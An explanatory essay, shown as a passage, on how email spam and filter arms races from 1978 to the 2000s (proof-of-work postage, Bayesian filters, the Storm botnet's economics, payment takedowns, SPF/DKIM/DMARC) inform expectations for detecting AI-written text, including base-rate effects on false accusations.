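# What the history of spam and fake-review arms races predicts about detecting AI-written text

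## How contests between senders and filters work

AI-text detection is the attempt to tell whether a text was written by a person or by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The problem is a few years old, but it resembles older contests between senders and filters. Email spam is bulk mail sent to people who did not ask for it. Search spam consists of web pages made to rank higher in search results than they deserve. A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle on a website, meant to let people in and keep programs out. Fake reviews praise or criticize a product on behalf of someone with an interest in its sales.

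In all of these cases, a gatekeeper (a mail provider, a search engine, a shop or a university) has to sort a stream of items, and some of the people who make the items want the gatekeeper to get it wrong. They can usually see whether they succeeded, for example by checking whether an email arrived or a page rose in the search results. They then try something else and the gatekeeper responds. This is an arms race, a contest in which each side changes its methods in response to the other. Reading handwritten postcodes is an easier task for software because people don't alter their handwriting to deceive it.

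Adversarial learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such contests. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models one as a game in which the defender first trains a filter, and the sender then observes what it can do and produces new data in response. Where several responses suit the sender equally well, the defender plans for the most damaging one. The order of play matters here because a filter learns from past items but has to classify future ones, so its accuracy before release is measured only against senders who had not yet seen it.

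*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models a defender facing someone who is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user who isn't trying to trick anybody. The game is at equilibrium when neither side can gain by changing its method alone. Plenty of spam can still get through at equilibrium, as long as blocking more of it would harm the defender more than it helps. The assumption that only attackers adapt is less safe for prose than for mail. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that human writers also change their habits in response to AI tools, so a detector (software that judges from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text) has to keep up with changes in both human and AI writing.

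### Error rates and base rates

Most filters and detectors compute a score for each item and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate or human-written items that the detector flags. The false-negative rate is the share of unwanted or AI-written items that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

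No threshold brings both rates to zero unless the two kinds of item never look alike. Schnell puts this as a formula. Suppose someone knew exactly how likely every possible text was to come from a person, and how likely to come from an AI. The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart those two distributions lie: it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. When the two sources are equally common, the best possible detector still has an average error of

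½ × (1 − TV).

At a TV of 0.9, the minimum error rate is 5%, and at 0 the detector does no better than chance. Better software can approach this limit but not pass it. A longer text may help because it can contain more evidence.

The right threshold for a filter depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hiding a genuine message usually does far more harm than letting an advertisement through, and some of the calculations in Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* assume it is ten times worse. Under that assumption, a filter should block a message only when the probability of spam exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. The ratio is presumably much higher when the mistake is a false accusation of cheating. Makers of AI-text detectors typically aim for few false accusations, which probably lets more AI text through, as Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) explain in *AI-written admissions essays are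 widespread but penalized*.

A teacher with a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates. The base rate is the share of all examined items that are actually what the filter is meant to catch.

The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how much of the text it checks is AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* says that Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks to universities, reported a false-positive rate of about 1% when it launched its AI detector. If 10% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 90 of its 990 flags, or one in eleven, are wrong. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 99 of the 9,900 human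 ones, so 99 of its 189 flags, or more than half, are wrong.

| Base rate | AI essays flagged | AI essays missed | Human essays flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 50 | 4,550 | 1% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 90 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 99 | 189 | 52% |

Reading a 1% false-positive rate as "1% of accusations are wrong" is the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked through a harsher case, searching a computer system's log records for break-ins. With two break-ins a day, each touching ten records out of a million, the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms were real. Catching more break-ins hardly helps, because there are so many false alarms. Schnell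 does the same calculation for essays, with a detector that catches 95% of AI text but wrongly flags 5% of human text. At a base rate of 1%, only about 16% of its flags are right. For the same reason, a result of "98% AI-generated" need not mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, since calculating that chance requires assuming a base rate.

In many places, the real base rate of AI-written text is well above 1%. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The figure was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. At one American master's programme in public policy, Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 had submitted at least one essay that a detector classified as mainly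 AI-written, though the programme forbade it. The two studies measure different things, since the web estimate includes pages that a person wrote and an AI revised, while the admissions study counted only essays that were primarily AI-written. AI writing is more a matter of degree than spam is, so the base rate depends on how much AI use it takes to count a text as AI-written.

The base rate of spam also changes over time. Fawcett describes a month of one person's mail in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. Spammers and ordinary correspondents act largely independently, so there is no reason for the amounts of spam and legitimate mail to rise and fall together.

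The share of items that a detector flags is not the base rate either. In the bottom row of the table the detector flags 1.89% of the essays when 1% are AI-written, and in the top row it flags 45.5% when half are. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the distortion:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate).

Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate correction, with two detectors and error rates that vary by language and kind of site. They estimate false positives largely from pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. The false-negative rate is harder to measure because it requires a collection of texts that are known to be AI-written and that resemble what people produce with AI today, and both the models and the ways people use them keep changing. Claims about how rarely a detector flags human writing therefore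 tend to be better supported than claims about how much AI text it catches.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the model draws "all", it computes new probabilities from "So long and thanks for all", and "the" is now the most likely next token at 0.77. Another run might draw "your" first and continue with different text.

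The finished text contains no record of the draws. A detector can look for a statistical trace, such as a run of words that a language model would have rated as likely. People who write plainly leave the same trace, which is one source of false positives. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) warn in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that detectors of this sort need constant retraining, because they depend on differences between machine and human text that can shrink as models improve. They propose a watermark, a statistical pattern that the AI provider puts into the draws and can later test for with a secret key.

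### What the sender earns

A filter does not have to stop everything. It has to stop enough that sending no longer pays. A sender makes a profit on the average item when

(1 − d) × c × r > k,

where d is the share of items that the gatekeeper blocks, c is the response rate among items that get through, r is the revenue per response and k is the cost of making and sending one item.

Suppose a sale brings in $50, one recipient in 100,000 buys, and each message costs a hundredth of a cent to send. Without a filter, the average message brings in a twentieth of a cent, five times its cost. (Real spam has also earned a tiny fraction of a cent per message.) If a filter blocks 80% of messages, the sender breaks even, and if it blocks 90%, the sender loses money. If the cost per message falls to a tenth of what it was, the filter has to block more than 98% to make the sender lose money. In general,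 the share blocked, d, must exceed 1 − k/(c × r), where k is the cost per message and c × r is the average revenue per message without a filter. As k falls, this threshold approaches 100%.

In these older contests, a language model that drafts reviews or web pages at almost no cost lowers k, and it also raises c if its prose persuades more readers. A filter that used to be good enough can then become inadequate even if its accuracy stays the same.

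Detection changes d. Economic friction, the first of three other kinds of remedy, leaves d unchanged and raises k by requiring money, time or effort for each item. With the invented figures, a charge of a tenth of a cent per message would put the sender out of business even without a filter, while a person who writes twenty emails a day would pay two cents a day. But someone would have to collect the charge, and a charity with 100,000 subscribers would pay $100 for every newsletter.

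Identity binding ties an item to an account, domain or person that can lose its standing. It raises k too, though less directly. If a new account costs A and the gatekeeper closes it after n items, each item costs an extra A/n. A one-dollar account that lasts for 1,000 messages adds a tenth of a cent to each, while one that lasts for 100,000 adds a thousandth of a cent, which the sender would barely notice. So identity binding still needs a way to spot bad behaviour, and it fails where new identities are cheap. It also raises d, because an account's whole record is easier to judge than one message, and once the record is bad the gatekeeper can refuse everything else from that account.

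Provenance is evidence of where an item came from that travels with it or that someone can look up, such as a signed record of a document's history or a shop's record that a reviewer bought the product. It acts on d, but the gatekeeper no longer has to guess from the content. Schnell describes this as changing the experiment. A watermark alters the machine's output so that it overlaps less with human writing, and a signed record gives the gatekeeper something to examine besides the text. Schnell also notes that a valid signature does not prove that the recorded history is true or complete. Missing evidence is a warning if nearly all honest makers supply it, but means very little if few do.

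The profit condition fits bulk senders better than it fits a student, who hands in one essay and cannot average the results over a million. For the student, r is roughly the value of the grade, and k includes the risk of punishment, which may matter more than any cost of production. A charge of a tenth of a cent would not deter a student.

### Stable methods and stable outcomes

Saying that detection "became stable" can mean two things. A stable method is a test that keeps working for years. A stable outcome means that the share of unwanted items reaching users stays low for years, even if the methods keep changing. A mail provider that rebuilds its filter every week and always lets through one spam message in a hundred has a stable outcome but not a stable method.

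A detection method can also keep working while detection as a whole fails. A watermark test might work for a decade on text that carries the mark while most AI text in circulation carries none. A forecast that every detector will be beaten could therefore be right about methods and still wrong about outcomes, so each of the older contests should be judged on both.

The second test is harder to apply to AI text. People who find spam in their inbox can report it, and the provider can count the reports. A teacher who mistakes an AI-written essay for a student's own work has nothing to report, so a school that misses one AI-written essay in ten may look much the same to its staff as a school that misses half.

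## Email spam, 1992 to 2004: filters that read the message and plans to charge for sending

The fight over email spam is the oldest of these contests. In 1978 Digital Equipment Corporation advertised a new computer to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Twenty years later spam was still about 10% of email, but by 2004 it was well over half. Between 1992 and 2004, some researchers tried to charge senders for each message, while others wrote software that recognised spam by its words.

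### Postage paid in computing time

The first plan to make senders spend computing time on each email came from Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, after one of them returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They chose computing time over money because they did not want a note to a friend to cost as much as a postage stamp. For each message, the sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle, which might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take about a thousand times as long as solving one, or bulk senders would need less time per message.

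The simplest version works like this:

1. The sender's program feeds the message, the time and the recipient's address into a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length. Call the result x.
2. The program looks for a number y whose square leaves the remainder x when divided by a certain very large prime number.
3. It sends y along with the message and the time.
4. The recipient's program calculates x again, squares y and compares the remainder with x. It discards the message if they don't match or if the time is out of date.

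With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, checking y takes one multiplication, while every known way of finding it takes about a thousand or more. Because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle, each answer works for only one recipient. If each answer took ten seconds to find, a mailing to a million people would keep one computer busy for almost four months.

The puzzles would also stop newsletters and conference announcements, so Dwork and Naor made exceptions. Each user would keep a list of frequent correspondents, who could send mail without solving a puzzle. Some more complicated puzzles have a secret shortcut, which a central authority could use to let approved bulk mail through for a fee. So even the first plan for economic friction depended partly on knowing who the sender was.

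Adam Back, who had not heard of this work, released a program that needed no central authority and announced it in *hash cash postage implementation* (1997). *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a simplified form. The sender's program takes a line of text that includes the recipient's address, adds a number, and computes the hash, trying one number after another until the hash begins with a required count of zeros. No faster method than trial and error is known, so k zeros take about 2ᵏ tries on average. The recipient checks the resulting token with a single hash and keeps a list of used tokens so that nobody can reuse one. If the text includes the date, the recipient can delete expired tokens from the list.

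In the 1997 example, a computer that made about 7,300 tries a second met a 17-bit requirement after 57,450 tries, or about eight seconds. A 20-bit requirement takes about a million tries on average, or more than two minutes per message on the same computer. A million messages would take about four and a half years. Back predicted that requiring 20 bits would put spammers "out of business overnight".

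### How high the price would have to be

How hard the puzzle for each message should be depends on what spammers earn and how much email honest people send. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated both, starting with a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about a dollar a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and the spammer wants to earn another dollar a day from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if sending became harder. With three buyers per 100,000 messages, an advertiser could afford it by making $33 on each sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in two dollars, and a puzzle that takes 43 seconds would limit it to that number.

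But many spammers didn't pay for computers, because they could hijack other people's. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines. In June 2004, each machine would have had to send 47,000 messages a day to produce all the world's spam. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 250 messages a day, so it would have to take 346 seconds per message.

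The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, which are exempt in this calculation. A limit of 250 a day is only about four times that average. A limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average, but an honest sender's old computer might take four times as long to solve each puzzle as a spammer's new one, which would reduce the margin to about eight times.

Laurie and Clayton then looked at one day's sending records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The stricter limit would have blocked some legitimate mail from 1.56% of them, and the looser one from 0.62%. Daily totals understate the problem, because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch theirs on just before they write. On an hourly basis, the limits would have hampered 13% and 5% of customers, respectively.

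The number of hijacked machines was a rough guess, and the records came from one provider. Still, Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme needed a gap of many orders of magnitude between honest senders and spammers, and the gap they had found was a factor of four or eight. Back objected that they had ignored schemes that charge only for a first message to a stranger. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) conceded that this might change the figures but thought it would bring "lots of complications".

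In *Proof of Work can Work*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that the computing time required to send a message could depend on the sender's reputation. According to a security company they cite, more than 95% of the mail from previously unseen internet addresses was spam or otherwise malicious. In the simpler of their two models, a new address must therefore spend 350 seconds computing for each message. After 14 messages with no spam flag, the requirement falls to 10 seconds. A single flag returns it to 350 seconds for the next 14 messages.

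In a simulation of this scheme, the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate mail. Each message took spammers an average of 349 seconds of computing time and honest senders 52. Most of those 52 seconds came from the filter's mistakes, since each false flag made the sender's next 14 messages take longer. An honest sender could still send more than 1,600 messages a day, compared with about 250 for a spammer.

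The scheme meets the objection raised by Laurie and Clayton's calculations, but it requires a filter that already catches 99% of spam, and a mail provider with such a filter needs postage much less. The scheme also assumes that spammers can't exploit other senders' good reputations. John Levine, a consultant, argued in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* that they would look up which hijacked machines had good records and send from those. Matthew Elvey replied in the comments that few machines send enough legitimate mail to earn such a record, and that their owners can afford to protect them.

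Levine also reported that Dwork had agreed, in conversation at a conference, that hijacked machines made the idea unusable. But in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018), Clayton recalled that Dwork had been entirely positive about proof-of-work on stage in 2004, at what seems to have been the same conference.

### Filters that learn from examples

The earliest filters were lists of hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent six months working on one. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

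A statistical filter learns which words help identify junk from messages that people have already sorted. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, trained one on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. They used naive Bayes, which treats each word as separate evidence and ignores that some words tend to appear together. The filter classed a message as junk only if it calculated a probability above 99.9%.

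Using words alone, the filter missed 5.7% of the junk and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the legitimate mail. Adding about 35 typical phrases barely helped. With about 20 more features from outside the wording, such as the type of address the sender used and whether the message arrived at night, the filter missed 1.7% of the junk and flagged no legitimate mail. These features produced the biggest improvement, but a detector of AI text does not have such evidence. The percentages imply that the test included only 76 legitimate messages, so the true false-positive rate could have been as high as 4%.

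Graham had not heard of this work when he built a similar filter from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It gives each word a score,

p = b ÷ (b + 2g),

where b is how often the word occurs per spam message and g is how often it occurs per legitimate message. Doubling g makes false positives less likely. Scores stay between 0.01 and 0.99, and a word the filter has not seen before gets 0.4. For each new message, the filter picks the 15 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

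P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)].

If P is above 0.9, the message goes in the spam folder.

A short message might contain three words that the filter uses, scored 0.99, 0.9 and 0.2. Multiplying the scores gives 0.1782, and multiplying one minus each score (0.01, 0.1 and 0.8) gives 0.0008. P is 0.1782 ÷ 0.1790, or about 0.996, so the filter blocks the message. If the spammer adds two innocent words that each score 0.05, P falls to about 0.38 and the message gets through. Each word multiplies the odds of spam by p ÷ (1 − p), where p is its score, so each added word divides the odds by 19 and the two together divide them by 361.

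The formula assumes that words occur independently and that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. Graham (2003) explains in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that he made the second assumption deliberately, because the share of spam changed so much from hour to hour that the base rate seemed useless for prediction.

Over one month, an improved version of Graham's filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages. By then it had wrongly flagged 5 of about 7,740 legitimate ones, or 0.06%, though Graham did not trust a rate based on so few errors. An earlier filter, from 1998, had caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Graham thought it did worse partly because it was trained on too few messages and partly because it ignored the headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route.

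These results come from one programmer's mail. No spam in the collection contained "Lisp", the name of a programming language, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Graham thought every user should have a personal filter, because a spammer who tuned a message to get past one person's filter would learn little about anyone else's. He proposed that mail programs have a second delete button for spam, so that users would train their filters as they deleted mail.

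Graham expected good filters to end spam by making it unprofitable. Sending a million messages cost about $200, and at best 15 people in a million responded. A filter that blocks 95% of spam makes it 20 times as expensive to reach the same number of people, and Graham doubted that many spammers had the margins to absorb that. Spammers who toned down their sales pitch to get past the filter would also get fewer responses. In the profit condition from the previous section, filters therefore reduce both the share of messages that arrive and the response rate.

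### How both sides adapted

In January 2003 Graham noted that spammers had not yet seriously tried to fool statistical filters. They changed their methods quickly once filters began to block their messages. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service, used a particular way of disguising letters. By 2004, after filters had been trained to detect this, the share had fallen to zero, while the share using a trick that was harder to detect had risen from 7% to 15%.

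Adding innocent words became one of the most common techniques, according to *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005). It works less reliably than the example above might suggest. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that Lowd and Meek found random or common words had little effect on a naive Bayes filter. Common words appear in both spam and legitimate mail, so their scores tend to be close to 0.5. A spammer needs to find words that score 0.05.

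Spammers can evade a filter more easily when they can see which messages get through. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) presented efficient ways to reverse-engineer filters that add up a weight for each word. Spammers targeting Hotmail used a cruder method, opening their own accounts and sending themselves test messages until one got through. These tests were useful because Hotmail's users shared a filter. With Graham's personal filters, a spammer's test account would not have had the same filter as other users' accounts.

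But a large provider can also learn from many users. Microsoft trained its first filter on the mail of 20 people, who sorted it by hand, and then didn't update it for months. Words like "free" and "money" remained good signs of spam for a long time, until filters became common enough that spammers avoided those words. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good mail, which gave it fresh examples of both, including new tricks that had just begun to work.

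The learning methods also improved. Naive Bayes scores each word separately, so it can count the same evidence twice when words often appear together. Logistic regression adjusts all the weights together to make the filter as accurate as possible on the training messages. It and similar methods could halve the amount of spam that naive Bayes missed. By 2007, a new filter could learn from more than a million messages in about an hour.

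Spammers can corrupt a filter that trains on incoming mail, because they write some of that mail. In experiments with SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled messages, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable. One of the defences tested greatly reduced the damage.

Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. Some techniques had worked well on Hotmail's old mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of release. Yet when researchers ran old and new filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to the results. Spammers may have been rotating through their tricks without getting better overall. That would explain why providers had to keep retraining their filters, and why spam did not get steadily harder to catch.

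Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between spammer and filter as a game in 2004. The spammer gains something when a message arrives but loses something with each change to it, for example because a weaker pitch sells less. Knowing how the filter works, the spammer looks for the change that gets the message through with the smallest loss, and makes it if the gain is larger. The filter's designer works out these changes in advance, and the new filter calculates how likely each innocent-looking message is to be disguised spam.

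In the worked example, two extra words lowered the score to 0.38, so an ordinary filter would accept the message. A filter built on the game would also account for how a spammer could have reached this score with little effort, and might block the message. The disadvantage is that it might also block honest messages that look just like disguised spam.

Lowd and Meek criticised the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Real spammers had to learn about the filter by sending test messages, which took time, and a provider could make that knowledge out of date by retraining the filter often.

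### Bill Gates's two-year forecast

In January 2004 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, forecast that spam would be solved within two years. Clayton recalled Gates saying it would take only months once Microsoft's Penny Black project caught on. The hope rested largely on charging senders. Penny Black, named after the first postage stamp, was a research project on postage for email. In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu (2007) describes how the sender would get a ticket for each message from a central server in return for any form of work, and the recipient would check with the server that the ticket was valid. Other proposals of the time would have required the sender to solve a puzzle that only people could solve, or to put up a small sum that the recipient might refund.

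Recipients could not insist on postage until most honest senders were using it, and senders had little reason to start until recipients insisted. Better puzzles could not fix this. Liu points out that models of proof-of-work, including the one he had developed with Camp, assumed everyone would adopt it. He also thought Microsoft's competitors would be reluctant to use a central server that could reveal who was writing to whom. Microsoft did build computational puzzles into its Outlook 2007 mail program, after the two years were up. Raising costs worked better against people who sent spam from Hotmail accounts, where a single company could set the terms for every sender.

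Meanwhile, spam kept growing. A filtering company estimated that it made up 56% of all email in November 2003 and 65% in June 2004, figures that Laurie and Clayton used in successive versions of their paper. In March 2006, two months after Gates's deadline, Liu and Camp cited a figure of as much as 85%, although this included viruses and other malicious mail.

Much less spam reached people's inboxes. In a 2003 test, the best commercial filters let through about six spam messages for every hundred legitimate ones. By 2007 most users found spam a tolerable annoyance that was no longer getting worse, even though it made up as much as 80% of all mail. Much of the reduction in inbox spam came from constantly retrained filters, along with checks on who had sent each message.

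## Email spam, 2004 to 2026: profits, sender authentication and reputation

By the mid-2000s filters caught most spam, but spammers kept sending more. Whether they could continue depended on how much each message earned, which hardly anyone outside the trade knew. In spring 2008, researchers in California found out by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by one group).

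### What 350 million messages earned

Storm's hijacked machines fetched their address lists and message templates through a layer of relay computers. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the templates, so that anyone who clicked on an ad for Storm's online pharmacy reached a harmless copy of the site. The copy had a working shopping cart but showed an error at checkout, and the researchers counted every attempt to pay as a sale.

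Over 26 days, the machines tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages through these relays. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them. About 10,500 people visited the shop, and 28 tried to buy something, spending just under $100 each on average. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million attempted messages. With only 28 attempted purchases, chance alone means the true rate could be between about $5 and $11 per million.

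These numbers can be put into the profit condition, (1 − d) × c × r > k. The first two terms multiply to give the share of all messages sent that led to a sale, which was one in 12.4 million. Laurie and Clayton had assumed three buyers per 100,000 messages, almost 400 times as many. Multiplying the actual share by the average sale, r, gives revenue of about 0.0008 cents per message. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, or 0.008 cents each, so k was about ten times the revenue. For a spammer who kept only half of each sale to break even, sending would have had to be about 20 times cheaper.

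The Storm botnet kept advertising the pharmacy anyway. The researchers suspected that the botnet's owners were selling the drugs themselves and paid nobody to deliver the spam, so their main cost would be the wages of a few programmers. From the roughly 1.5% of the botnet they had watched, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused, but they warned against relying on such a small sample.

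If the revenue estimate is even roughly right, this kind of spam could bear very little extra cost. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have exceeded the pharmacy's entire income from the campaign. This gives some support to the earlier proposals to charge postage, although requiring computing time for each message instead would have burdened the owners of the hijacked machines.

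Filters had already blocked most of the messages before recipients could see them. The researchers added their own test accounts to the address lists, and Gmail delivered about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy messages to the inbox. Hotmail delivered none, while a commercial filter at the researchers' department missed about one in 760. These figures come from a single campaign, so they don't show which provider had the best filter.

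Spam cost everyone else far more than it earned spammers and the merchants they advertised. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year and brought in about $200 million a year worldwide. That is roughly $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, not counting harm in other countries. The cost would have been much higher if firms had not spent money on filtering, so a low share of spam in the inbox can be expensive to maintain.

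### Cutting off hosts and banks

Filtering leaves spammers in business. Several campaigns between 2008 and 2012 targeted the services spammers needed, starting with their computers. On 11 November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after a *Washington Post* investigation into its customers. McColo housed the servers that controlled six large botnets, and without those servers the hijacked computers in the botnets stopped sending spam.

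According to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, volume fell by 70%. Spamhaus, an organisation that publishes lists of addresses known to send spam, saw a drop of about 60%. It is hard to attribute the drop to anything else, because McColo's botnets began sending again when another carrier reconnected it for a few hours. But by late January volume had grown by 156% from its low point, to roughly three-quarters of the old level. According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), it was fully back by the second half of March, about four months after what was then the biggest takedown. The rebuilt botnets seemed sturdier, with each one sending less, perhaps to avoid exposing another host.

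Users probably noticed less of a difference than these figures suggest, because simple checks had already been stopping much of the spam that disappeared. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Rejections of mail to non-existent addresses fell from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000, and messages caught by a blocklist of senders fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Spamhaus similarly explained that some providers reported a drop of only 5% because they were probably counting the spam that remained after blocklists had filtered their mail.

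Servers were also easy to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for parts of the spam business that weren't. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, traced who supplied the domains and servers, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the payments. Most spammers were salespeople working on commission for an "affiliate programme", which ran the shop, shipped the goods, handled payment and paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale.

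A new domain cost as little as a dollar, and a virtual server rented for $30 a month. But a new bank account for a risky online business took days or weeks to set up, and few banks would offer one. Three banks handled payment for more than 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, counterfeit watches and pirated software in the study. This estimate assumes that all sites in the same programme used the same bank, which repeated orders largely confirmed.

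Soon afterwards, drug and software companies put the idea into practice. A company's investigator bought from a site, the card network traced the payment to a bank, and the bank had to close the seller's account or risk a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years, placing orders throughout. Whenever an account went out of use, the researchers checked where the programme's next payment went.

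| Next payment after an account went out of use | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful order | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints forced programmes to change banks, which was expensive because banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue for months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. Whether complaints put programmes out of business depended on the trade. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop taking payments after a complaint, while drug sellers were slightly less likely to stop. The numbers are small and the complaints were not assigned at random, but the difference fits how the two campaigns worked. Software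 companies had pursued every programme and every new account, and in late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum announced that all the programmes selling pirated software had closed. The complaints against pharmacies covered only part of a larger and more profitable market.

Pharmacies survived by making it harder to buy from them. One started asking new customers for photo identification, and a spammer who worked for it reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Another spammer complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm". Sellers also disguised more of their transactions. The share carrying the correct category code for medicines fell from about 90% in 2010 to around 30% by mid-2012. In the profit condition, cutting off payment lowers r, the revenue per response, for every message at once, however well the spammer evades filters. But it only works on spam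 that sells something by card, and not on messages that steal passwords, for example, because they don't rely on a merchant account that could be closed.

Google took a similar approach with the fake accounts that spammers use. Google (2015) studied what sellers needed to register these accounts in bulk, and used the findings to raise the black-market price of fake Google accounts by 30–40%. Closing accounts sooner has a larger effect, because halving the number of messages an account can send doubles its cost per message.

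### Checking which domain sent a message

A mail server can refuse a message before reading it if the sending machine has a bad record. The Storm researchers checked the hijacked machines in their study against one widely used blocklist. It included 81% of the machines that reported on their deliveries, and most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam. Half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half. But an internet address doesn't identify a sender reliably, because botnet owners can always hijack another computer and one address may serve many honest customers.

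Domains, like the part of an email address after the @ sign, make better identities because their owners usually keep them for years. But email was designed without any check on the sender's name, so anyone could write any domain in the From line. Three systems now deal with this. Suppose a shop that owns shop.example hires a mailing company, mailer.example, to send its newsletter.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the server that sends an email. A domain's owner publishes a list in the domain name system, the internet's public directory, of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the connecting server is on the list for the domain in the return address, which is used for failed deliveries and which readers normally don't see. A pass proves that this domain authorised the server, but the From line could still name somebody else. SPF tends to fail when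 a recipient forwards mail from one account to another, because the forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets the receiver of a message verify a signature added by the sender's server. The server hashes the message body and uses a secret key to sign the hash together with chosen header lines, such as the From line. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, which it gets from the signing domain's directory entry. A pass proves that someone with that domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. The signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer will break it. The signing domain can differ from the one in the From line, and a valid signature doesn't show that the message is honest or wanted.

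DMARC, which stands for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, connects both checks to the name that readers see:

1. The receiver takes the domain from the From line, here shop.example.
2. It runs SPF and DKIM, and checks whether either has passed for that domain or, by default, for another domain of the same organisation.
3. If neither has, it looks up what the owner of shop.example wants done with such mail: nothing special, treating it as suspicious, or rejecting it.
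4. It decides what to do with the message and can send the owner a report.

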